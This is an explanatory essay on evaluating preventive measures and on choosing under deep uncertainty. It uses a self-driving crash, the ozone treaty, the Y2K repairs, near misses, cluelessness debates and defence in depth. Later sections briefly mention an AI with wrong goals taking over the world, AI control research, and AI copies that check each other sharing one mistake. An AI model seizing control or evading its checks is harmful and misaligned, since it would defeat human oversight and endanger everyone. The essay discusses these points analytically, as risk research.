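The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, it was too late to avoid the crash, and the software was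 not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. To find out whether the braking would have helped, Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour, compared with 39 in the real crash. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, then recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

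Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possibilities, and nobody knows how likely each one was, so the results don't show that the brakes had an 85% chance of preventing the crash. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In separate European tests, a related Volvo model avoided a crossing pedestrian at speeds of up to 37 miles per hour, but the Uber car had approached at 45. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

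Leaving the Volvo system on might not have worked as well as it did in the simulation. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the radar frequency and set which system had priority in different circumstances. Doing this work before testing the car on public roads was therefore the intervention most likely to have saved the woman.

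Other changes might also have saved her. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her. Uber and Volvo each had an interest in the results of their own simulations, but the track test gives some independent support to Volvo's.

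This is unusually good evidence about a single case. The sensors recorded the last few seconds in detail, and engineers understand how cars brake. Uber's earlier safety record was much less informative. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. But if each trip had a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, there would still have been a 37% chance of no deaths in 50,000 trips.

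### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

Decades of history are harder to reconstruct than a few seconds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments committed countries to phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

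To estimate what the treaty prevented, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had 17% less ozone in 2020 than in 1980, and 67% less in 2065. In the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled by 2060.

The evidence that chlorine destroys ozone is strong. Scientists have measured the reactions in laboratories and found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing over Antarctica. After countries cut production, atmospheric chlorine stopped rising and began to fall. This let researchers check an intermediate step without waiting to see whether the ozone layer recovered. Monitoring also helped them notice when the treaty was failing. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11,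 had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

The assumption of 3% growth is harder to test. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Without a treaty, other countries might have followed, or companies might have found cheaper substitutes. At 3% growth a year, production increases about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, but at 1% it only about doubles. The simulation is therefore better evidence that heavy use of CFCs would have been disastrous than that it would have continued.

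### Were the Year 2000 repairs necessary?

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, finding and fixing the problem. Few serious failures occurred when 2000 arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster, while others thought the danger had been exaggerated.

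Countries that had done less offer a possible comparison. The economist John Quiggin, who thinks much of the work was unnecessary, points out that countries and small organisations that made little effort also had few serious problems. He argues that for many less important systems, it would have been better to wait and fix whatever failed.

But the comparison is imperfect, because the countries that spent less on repairs were often less dependent on computers. They could also buy software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and those that started late could learn from other people's work. They may therefore have had few problems at the new year partly because of repairs made elsewhere.

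The best evidence comes from individual systems. Engineers could take an unrepaired copy of a program, set its clock forward to 2000, and see what happened. Some faults also escaped repair and caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and nobody noticed for months. This evidence shows that the fault could be serious, but not how many systems would have failed without repairs.

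Tests of separate programs also could not fully show what would have happened if many had failed at once. A power company might cope with a faulty billing system, but not if its suppliers, telephones and banks all failed in the same week. Probably some repairs prevented serious harm and others achieved nothing. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people treat the repairs as a single repair when they ask whether they worked.

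### Learning from near misses

Near misses can provide evidence about a danger without a disaster having to happen. Suppose a disaster with a yearly risk of 1% can happen only after a less serious incident with a yearly risk of 10%. If a measure is meant to halve both risks, 43 years without an incident would be about ten times as likely if it works as if it has no effect. Equally strong evidence from the absence of disasters would take 457 years. But counting incidents can test only measures that act before the incident. An emergency spillway, for example, can stop a reservoir from overflowing its dam without making dangerously high water any rarer.

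People often learn the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define these as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers treat near misses as successes and then feel safer. In one of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through dangerous weather. Everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also learned about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices, even though the calculated risk was the same for both.

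Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Their scenarios included a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

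Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. In the Mars experiment, participants knew the probability of failure, so an earlier escape gave them no reason to revise it. But if nobody knows how strong a levee is, the fact that it held in one storm is some evidence of strength. If the water came within an inch of the top, however, the near miss may be a reason for concern.

*Counterfactual catastrophes* (Jehn, 2024) describes a way to learn from near misses. Researchers start with a real event and ask what could have made it worse, changing as little as possible and staying consistent with known facts. For the New York subway, this exercise showed that the system had narrowly escaped major flooding in the past, and that a flood in the tunnels would damage signal equipment that would be hard to replace. The transport authority decided to remove this equipment whenever flooding seemed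 likely, and trains resumed quickly after a later flood.

Jehn stresses that such stories show what is plausible, not how probable it is. In New York, the flood did come, so people could see that the equipment was safe while the tunnels were under water. If someone had prevented the flood itself, people would have had no visible evidence that the prevention worked.

Uber had similar opportunities to learn before the crash in Tempe. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the cars were driving themselves. The company could have examined these encounters and discovered that its software did not expect people to cross there.

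### Comparing the evidence

The best kind of evidence depends on whether we want to know a measure's average effect, its effect in one case, or its effect on the whole world.

| Evidence | Where it is most useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet record | Frequent harms whose earlier risk is well established | It fits both a successful measure and a false alarm |
| A randomised trial | Finding the average effect across many similar cases | It cannot identify the cases in which the measure made the difference |
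| Comparisons without a trial | Harms that recur in many places | Places that acted may differ from those that did not, or may have helped them |
| Reconstruction of one event | Brief events with detailed recordings and well-understood mechanisms | Somebody must choose which alternative to reconstruct |
| A model of the world without the measure | Global measures with a well-tested mechanism | It needs assumptions about what people would have done |
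| Near misses | Rare harms with more frequent early stages | The measure may affect near misses and disasters differently |

A randomised trial is usually the strongest evidence that a measure reduces harm in general. A good reconstruction can be better evidence of whether the measure would have prevented a particular death, because investigators can use facts about that case. The evidence for the Montreal Protocol is stronger than the evidence for the Year 2000 repairs as a whole, because a single chemical mechanism explains the predicted damage and scientists have checked that mechanism independently.

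Testing one step directly can be much quicker than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose attackers succeed half the time against an unprotected computer system, and a safeguard may reduce this to a quarter. Security testers stage 20 independent attacks, and five succeed. That result is about 14 times as likely if the safeguard works as if it has no effect, which is stronger evidence than 457 quiet years would provide in the earlier example. But it is evidence only about attacks like the staged ones. A real attacker might be more skilled or find another way in, so the tests are weaker evidence about the total risk of a catastrophe.

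### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians may have little reason to prevent disasters if voters cannot see the benefit. Healy and Malhotra compared voting with federal disaster spending across more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national changes from one election to the next.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election increased the governing party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

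One explanation they suggest is that people cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. They did not test this separately, and another of their results suggests it is incomplete. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris, even though people can easily see it. Voters may simply prefer money they receive themselves. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward that kind of preparedness spending too.

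Later research disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. *The politics of disaster prevention* reports strong support for it in surveys, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief, and finds supporting evidence in election results. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that the earlier study inferred what voters wanted from how they voted instead of asking them. It also cites a 2023 study in which people divided $100 million between relief and preparedness. The median answer gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the government provides.

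Both findings could be true. People may support prevention when a researcher asks about it, but not know what the government has done or whether it worked. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness*, proposes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but are less sure that preparedness will work. He tested this in rural Malawi by asking people to choose between imaginary candidates with different disaster policies.

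Making prevention more visible might help. In the late 1990s, an American programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Compared with their 1996 results, the governing Democrats did 1.9 percentage points better in 2000 in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme's preparations there reportedly helped to limit the damage.

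## How should a decision-maker choose when effects cannot be verified?

An earthquake tested Seattle's preparations. Most measures against rare catastrophes never get such a test, so the people who choose them may never learn whether another choice would have been better.

The owner of Mackie's house has a small version of this problem. As before, her wiring has a 0.20 chance of burning the house down this winter, and the rumoured oil stove, if it exists, independently has a 0.30 chance of doing so. She can afford only one of two measures. Option X, rewiring the house, would eliminate the risk from the wiring. Option Y, hiring a caretaker, would prevent half of all short circuits and half of all stove accidents.

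| Risk of fire this winter | No stove | Stove exists |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| X: rewire | 0 | 0.30 |
| Y: hire a caretaker | 0.10 | 0.235 |

With a stove, the caretaker leaves risks of 0.10 and 0.15, so the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.235. Both options are better than doing nothing whether or not there is a stove, but rewiring is the better of the two if there is no stove, and the caretaker is better if there is one.

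### Three rules for one choice

The owner could choose the option with the lowest expected risk. Let c be the probability she assigns to there being no stove. The expected risk is 0.30(1 − c) with rewiring and 0.10c + 0.235(1 − c) with the caretaker. Rewiring has the lower expected risk if c is above 0.065/0.165, or about 0.39.

She could instead minimise the worst-case risk, which is 0.30 with rewiring and 0.235 with the caretaker. She would then hire the caretaker.

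Or she could minimise her greatest possible regret, where regret is the extra risk she runs compared with the best option for her actual situation. If she rewires, her regret is 0 without a stove and 0.30 − 0.235 = 0.065 with one. If she hires the caretaker, it is 0.10 without a stove and 0 with one. Her greatest possible regret is 0.065 if she rewires and 0.10 if she hires the caretaker, so she would rewire under this rule.

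Choosing by expected risk requires a credence, and it treats a percentage point of risk as equally bad whether or not there is a stove. The best objection is that the credence may be a guess, and the choice can depend on it. If the decision-maker's credence that there is no stove is 0.4, rewiring leaves a risk of 0.180 and the caretaker leaves 0.181. At 0.35, the caretaker is better. When a small change in her credence reverses the choice, the two options are almost equally good, so a small error adds little risk. A large error can add more. If she is 90% sure that there is no stove when her evidence supports only 10%, she will rewire and run a risk of 0.27 instead of about 0.22.

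She can apply the worst-case rule without estimating how likely it is that there is a stove. The rule makes most sense against an opponent who will see what she has done and attack whatever she left exposed. Whether there is a stove does not depend on what she does, and here the rule can be far too cautious. Even if she were 99% sure that there was no stove, she would have to hire the caretaker and accept a risk of about 0.10, when rewiring would leave a risk of only 0.003. The rule also depends on which possibilities she lists. If she added a meteorite that would destroy the house whatever she did, the worst case would be equally bad for both options, and the rule could not help her choose between them.

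Minimising regret also needs no credence, and it takes account of what she might lose by being too cautious. However, her choice between two options can depend on a third that she does not take. Suppose an electrician offers option Z, which is to remove any stove and repair the worst of the wiring, leaving a risk of 0.15 whether or not there is a stove. The greatest regret with rewiring rises to 0.15, because Z would be that much better if there were a stove. The greatest regret with Z is also 0.15, because rewiring would be that much better if there were none. With the caretaker it is still 0.10, so under this rule she should now hire him. Yet whatever her credence, either rewiring or Z has a lower expected risk than hiring the caretaker.

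Policy analysts sometimes use a fourth rule, robust satisficing, which selects the option that is good enough in the most situations. If the owner can tolerate a risk of 0.25, the rule favors the caretaker, because that option is good enough in both situations and rewiring in only one. If she can tolerate only 0.05, it favors rewiring, which is good enough in one situation, while the caretaker is good enough in neither. The choice therefore depends on her limit, which may be as hard to justify as a credence.

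If the owner has any evidence about the stove, she should use expected risk, because the other rules ignore how likely the stove is to cause a fire. She can still use the worst case to plan for being wrong, for example by keeping her insurance after rewiring.

### Why the best-looking option usually disappoints

These rules all use the figures in the table as if they were correct, but real figures are estimates. An option may look best only because somebody overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the highest estimate therefore leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

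Their illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post by lukeprog, quotes a textbook in which it is about twice the standard deviation with 30 options.

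The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ a lot, because errors then have less effect on which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper changed some of its figures but not this conclusion.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good options of this kind tend to be before anyone analyses a particular one. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

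m + (V − m) × s²/(s² + e²),

where V is the original estimate, e is the standard deviation of its error, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior.

Suppose that some measures against a danger help and others do harm, so that they save 0 lives per €10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a new measure saves 5, with a standard error of 2. The fraction of the estimate to keep is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 1. A second measure has an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 0.5. Its fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and its corrected estimate is 2.4, so it is the better choice.

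A commenter on lukeprog's post shows how this can happen with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable and range from 36 to 60. Somebody who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

If every estimate has the same error and the same prior, the correction doesn't change how the measures rank, but it still matters when the decision-maker compares benefits with costs. A measure with an estimated benefit of 5 may seem well worth a cost of 2, but it isn't if its corrected benefit is 1.

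The hard part is choosing the prior. If the standard deviation of the true effects is 3 instead of 1, an estimate of 5 with an error of 2 becomes about 3.5. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction does not fully remove the bias if the prior is wrong. Another commenter on lukeprog's post makes a similar complaint and asks whether anyone has tried the method on existential risks.

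With many comparable options, analysts can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If 20 estimates have a variance of 5 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true effects have a variance of about 1. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later. Companies that run many randomised trials of their products can do the same. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) says that the trials a company selects for launch often overstate the effect, and proposes a correction of this kind.

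Estimates of how well a measure would prevent an unprecedented catastrophe most need correcting towards a prior, because their errors are large, but there is also the least data for estimating that prior. A sensible response is to be more sceptical of an impressive estimate when it depends on a long chain of untested assumptions. Even a good correction cannot remove an error that all the estimates share. For example, if every analyst has overlooked the same cause, comparing their estimates will not reveal it.

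### When a measure might do more harm than good

So far, both of the owner's options have at least reduced the risk. Some philosophers doubt that we can know even this much about acts with long-lasting effects. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who is born can have consequences for centuries, possibly far larger than those we can foresee. Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences overall.

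In the 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that cases like the bandit's are less troubling than they seem. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant if he spared the woman than if he killed her, so he could ignore that possibility and consider only what he could foresee. Greaves finds other cases harder. Giving families mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. The donor has specific reasons to expect both benefits and harms and no clear way to weigh them, so the donor cannot assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

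Andreas Mogensen develops this problem using imprecise probabilities. A person has a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence, instead of a single credence. Under a rule called maximality, she may call one option better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

Suppose the owner can say only that her credence that there is no stove is between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.2, rewiring leaves a risk of 0.24 and the caretaker leaves 0.208. At 0.6, rewiring leaves 0.12 and the caretaker leaves 0.154. Neither option is better throughout the range, so she cannot rank them. This is not a tie, because making rewiring one percentage point better in both situations would break a tie but would not settle this comparison. She can still rule out doing nothing, which is worse at every credence in the range.

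Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Many people who want to do as much good as possible feel sure that the first is better. But if saving lives might also raise or lower the risk of human extinction, a reasonable set of probability functions may include some under which the first is worse. Mogensen argues that, on plausible assumptions about our evidence, an impartial donor who accepts both imprecise probabilities and maximality is not required to prefer the nets.

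### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor has at least some idea of the effects she is trying to weigh. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, argues that much of the problem comes from effects we have never considered, or can describe only vaguely. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone, everywhere and at all times, we need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better.
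2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of total consequences is that coarse for any pair of acts.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to choose any act over any other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, explains how a comparison between possible futures would work. We start with a broad possibility, such as an AI system with the wrong goals taking control of the world. The AI could then fill the universe with paperclips, or it could leave humans 1% of what they might have had. One reasonable probability function gives the first version a probability of 0.8, while another gives it 0.2. If the first version is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the takeover is worth 0.2 under one function and 0.8 under the other. The takeover is therefore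 worse than a future worth 0.5 under the first function, but better under the second.

Adding more detail does not necessarily help, because the number of categories grows quickly and each still contains many different futures. The possibilities we think of may also be a biased sample, because people who want to act may more easily imagine how an intervention would help, and risk-averse people may more easily imagine how it would fail.

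DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. This research is meant to make an AI takeover less likely, but it might also make companies complacent, speed up AI development, or draw researchers away from better projects. He gives its effect on the probability of a lasting AI takeover as anywhere from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1, and its effect on the probability of a lasting future under benevolent humans as anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 1. He says that he made up these numbers and that we have no good reason to choose narrower ranges.

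These doubts are about whether the intervention would have its intended effect without causing other harm. DiGiovanni also asks whether the intended effect would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* examines a related doubt about whether the long-term future will contain more good than bad. Under a strong form of that doubt, reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

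### Do these arguments leave us with no reason to act?

William MacAskill and others reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average, because we do not know which will be larger. According to DiGiovanni, not knowing the direction of an effect is no reason to treat both directions as exactly balanced. Learning of one new danger may also change what we expect from undiscovered dangers.

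Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise, but deny that they are imprecise enough to undermine the case for acting. They do not think any reasonable probability function implies that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. The disagreement is partly empirical, and evidence about the particular project could help settle it.

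Another objection is that incomplete preferences make a person exploitable. Suppose the owner has a contract to rewire the house at a €100 discount. She cannot rank rewiring against the caretaker, so she agrees to swap the contract for the caretaker. She then agrees to swap back without the discount, and ends up with the same rewiring for €100 more. DiGiovanni replies that this argument depends on a principle about sequences of choices that is much less plausible than his own premises. The owner could also remember the discount and refuse the second swap.

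dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tries to move the debate beyond intuitions by simulating agents who act on their best guesses and agents who refuse to rank incomparable options. But somebody who writes a simulation has to specify how its world works. DiGiovanni's general reply to claims that best guesses lead to better decisions is that they assume the precise probabilities, or the standard of success, that he disputes.

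Ngo asks why the argument does not also apply to ordinary decisions, where we too use rough models and overlook things. DiGiovanni answers that we usually understand how local choices work and have often succeeded in similar cases. He thinks a comparison becomes unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details.

DiGiovanni's answer also limits how far the argument applies to prevention. A government that wants to reduce deaths from a disease over the next ten years is not trying to compare every consequence for the rest of time, and it may have good evidence about how the disease spreads and how vaccines work. He also says other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us if impartial concern for total consequences cannot.

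But a narrower aim doesn't completely remove the problem. AI control could make companies complacent within a few years, so someone who cares only about AI accidents in the next decade still has to ask whether working on it might cause more of them. She can study how companies respond to new safety tools, which is easier than predicting effects over the next million years.

Which premise a decision-maker rejects could affect what she does. She would probably give priority to problems closer to the present if she thinks we may set aside effects about which we are clueless, but would try to include those effects if she thinks we should always form a best guess. The dispute is far from settled. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate.

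### Target a step that many routes share

Decision-makers also use rules of thumb meant to work even when they cannot compare every consequence. One is to intervene at a step that many routes to catastrophe share. For example, Convergence Analysis suggests that more careful norms for publishing research could reduce the spread of dangerous information from many technologies at once.

This advice is strongest when people understand the routes well, because an unknown route may lack the step that all the known ones share. Someone who is unsure can calculate how confident she must be that every route shares the step for blocking it to be better than a broader measure. The owner, for example, had to be about 39% confident that the wiring was the only route.

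A step shared by many routes to a catastrophe may also be useful for other purposes. Preventing all research on viruses would block many routes to a pandemic, but it would also block vaccine development.

### Build several layers of defence

A second rule is to avoid relying on one barrier. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger must get through before it can cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

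p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability of a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

Halving c, g or e halves p, so it is better to compare relative reductions than percentage-point reductions. For example, if c is 0.5, g is 0.2 and e is 0.1, then p is 1%. Cutting c by 10 percentage points lowers p to 0.8%, but cutting g by the same amount lowers it to 0.5%.

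Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out. Suppose the first €1 million spent on any layer halves its chance of failing, the second million cuts the remaining chance by a quarter, and the third cuts it by a tenth. Spending €3 million on one layer leaves about 34% of the original risk, while spending €1 million on each leaves 12.5%. A decision-maker with only €1 million should spend it all on one layer.

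Spending on every layer can also be wasteful. If a large asteroid hits Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do to contain it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would invest in deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. Layers can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment.

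Layered defence fails most seriously when the layers share a weakness, which can lead to what engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose each of three layers fails one time in ten, and about half of those failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a government that ignores warnings. If the remaining failures are independent, all three layers fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all failures were independent.

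A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce this risk, but making the shared cause half as likely would roughly halve it. The formula for p still works because g and e, here about 53% and 95%, are the probabilities that later layers fail once the earlier ones have failed. Someone who tested each layer separately would find that each fails 10% of the time and conclude that the system was very safe.

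Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend working on risk factors, which weaken several defences without causing extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, might make countries less willing to cooperate against a pandemic. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced many planes to divert there, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing aircraft off the runway.

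If a company uses copies of one AI model to check each other's work, all the copies may make the same mistake. Adding more copies would then protect much less than adding a check that works differently. But even different AI models and human reviewers could make the same mistake if they all relied on the same misleading test results.

### Act at every point

In *Every point of intervention*, TsviBT (2025) assumes that advanced AI will kill everyone unless people intervene, and argues that those trying to prevent this should consider every point where they might intervene, including research funding, public opinion, universities and treaties. He compares the strategy to a full-court press in basketball, where defenders challenge their opponents all over the court instead of waiting near the basket. A press gives defenders more chances to stop an attack, but it tires them and leaves fewer of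 them near the basket.

In his example, a disaster requires five events, each with a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, the probability of disaster is about 59%. Lowering each event's probability to 0.8 reduces this to about 33%. Applying the same total reduction to just one event, which lowers its probability to 0.4, reduces the probability of disaster to about 26%.

The case for acting everywhere therefore depends on how much effort each intervention takes. TsviBT notes that each event can often happen in several ways, some much easier to prevent than others. Small reductions at five points may then take less effort than a large reduction at one. He also points out that some approaches are neglected. When someone working to interest the French government in AI risk doubted that this work mattered, because people tend to focus on the United States and China, TsviBT argued that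 it was valuable.

If two failures tend to occur together, he suggests looking for a shared cause. For example, two research groups might both continue dangerous work because they have the same funder, and persuading that funder could affect both.

Acting at many points works badly when each project needs a minimum amount of effort. If volunteers have 15,000 sandbags and each of three villages needs 10,000, dividing the bags equally protects none of them. It also creates more chances to cause harm. With 20 projects that each have an independent 5% chance of seriously backfiring, the chance that at least one backfires is about 64%. TsviBT warns that many plans do harm and that his approach does not help much with setting priorities, so it is more useful for finding options than for choosing among them.

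### Pay for information

Before choosing, the owner could pay an inspector to look for the stove. Suppose she thinks the probability that there is no stove is 0.4. Without an inspection, she would rewire and face an expected risk of 0.18. If the inspector is certain to find any stove, she can rewire if there is none and hire the caretaker if there is one. The expected risk is then 0.6 × 0.235 = 0.141, so the inspection reduces the risk by 0.039. For a €300,000 house, that reduction is worth €11,700.

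If the inspector misses half of all stoves but never reports one by mistake, the inspection is worth half as much, or €5,850. The owner would rewire if the inspector found nothing, because the stove would then seem less likely. An inspection would be worth nothing if she would make the same choice whatever he reported.

Waiting for information can also be dangerous. Suppose the winter lasts three months, the risk is spread evenly across it, and the inspection takes a month. Leaving the house unprotected for that month loses about a third of the benefit of rewiring, which adds about 0.055 to the risk. The inspection can then improve the owner's choice for only the remaining two months, which reduces the risk by about 0.026 on average. Since waiting adds more risk than the inspection removes, she should rewire immediately.

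Information about a catastrophe can be harmful, because a published list of weaknesses may help an attacker. A search for routes to catastrophe can also miss those that nobody knows how to look for. DiGiovanni's argument applies to research too, because the long-term effects of research may be as unclear as those of any other act.

He suggests a way to learn something even when the final effects cannot be checked. Researchers could test forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered that they had overlooked something important, and in fields where this has been rare, to see which methods still work when surprises are common. Success in those fields would be some reason to trust a method elsewhere, though an unprecedented catastrophe might differ from all of them.

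### Prefer steps that can be undone

A reversible step lets a decision-maker change course after learning more. If the caretaker works by the month, the owner can hire him while the inspector looks for the stove. Given her current credence, he reduces the risk almost as much as rewiring would, so waiting for the inspection adds little risk. She can then keep him or, if she can still afford it, rewire.

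The value of being able to change course depends on learning something and acting on it. A six-month pause in AI training is of little use as an experiment if nobody can tell afterward whether it reduced the danger.

A policy may also be harder to reverse than it looks. A government can repeal a law that allowed scientists to publish a dangerous technique, but it cannot make everyone forget the technique. Doing nothing can be irreversible too if the catastrophe happens before anyone acts.

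Sometimes a step works better if it is hard to undo. If one country promises to give up a dangerous technology only until its next election, its rivals may prepare for the promise to end. A treaty with inspections and penalties could give them more reason to hold back, but it would also be harder to correct if it proved to be a mistake.
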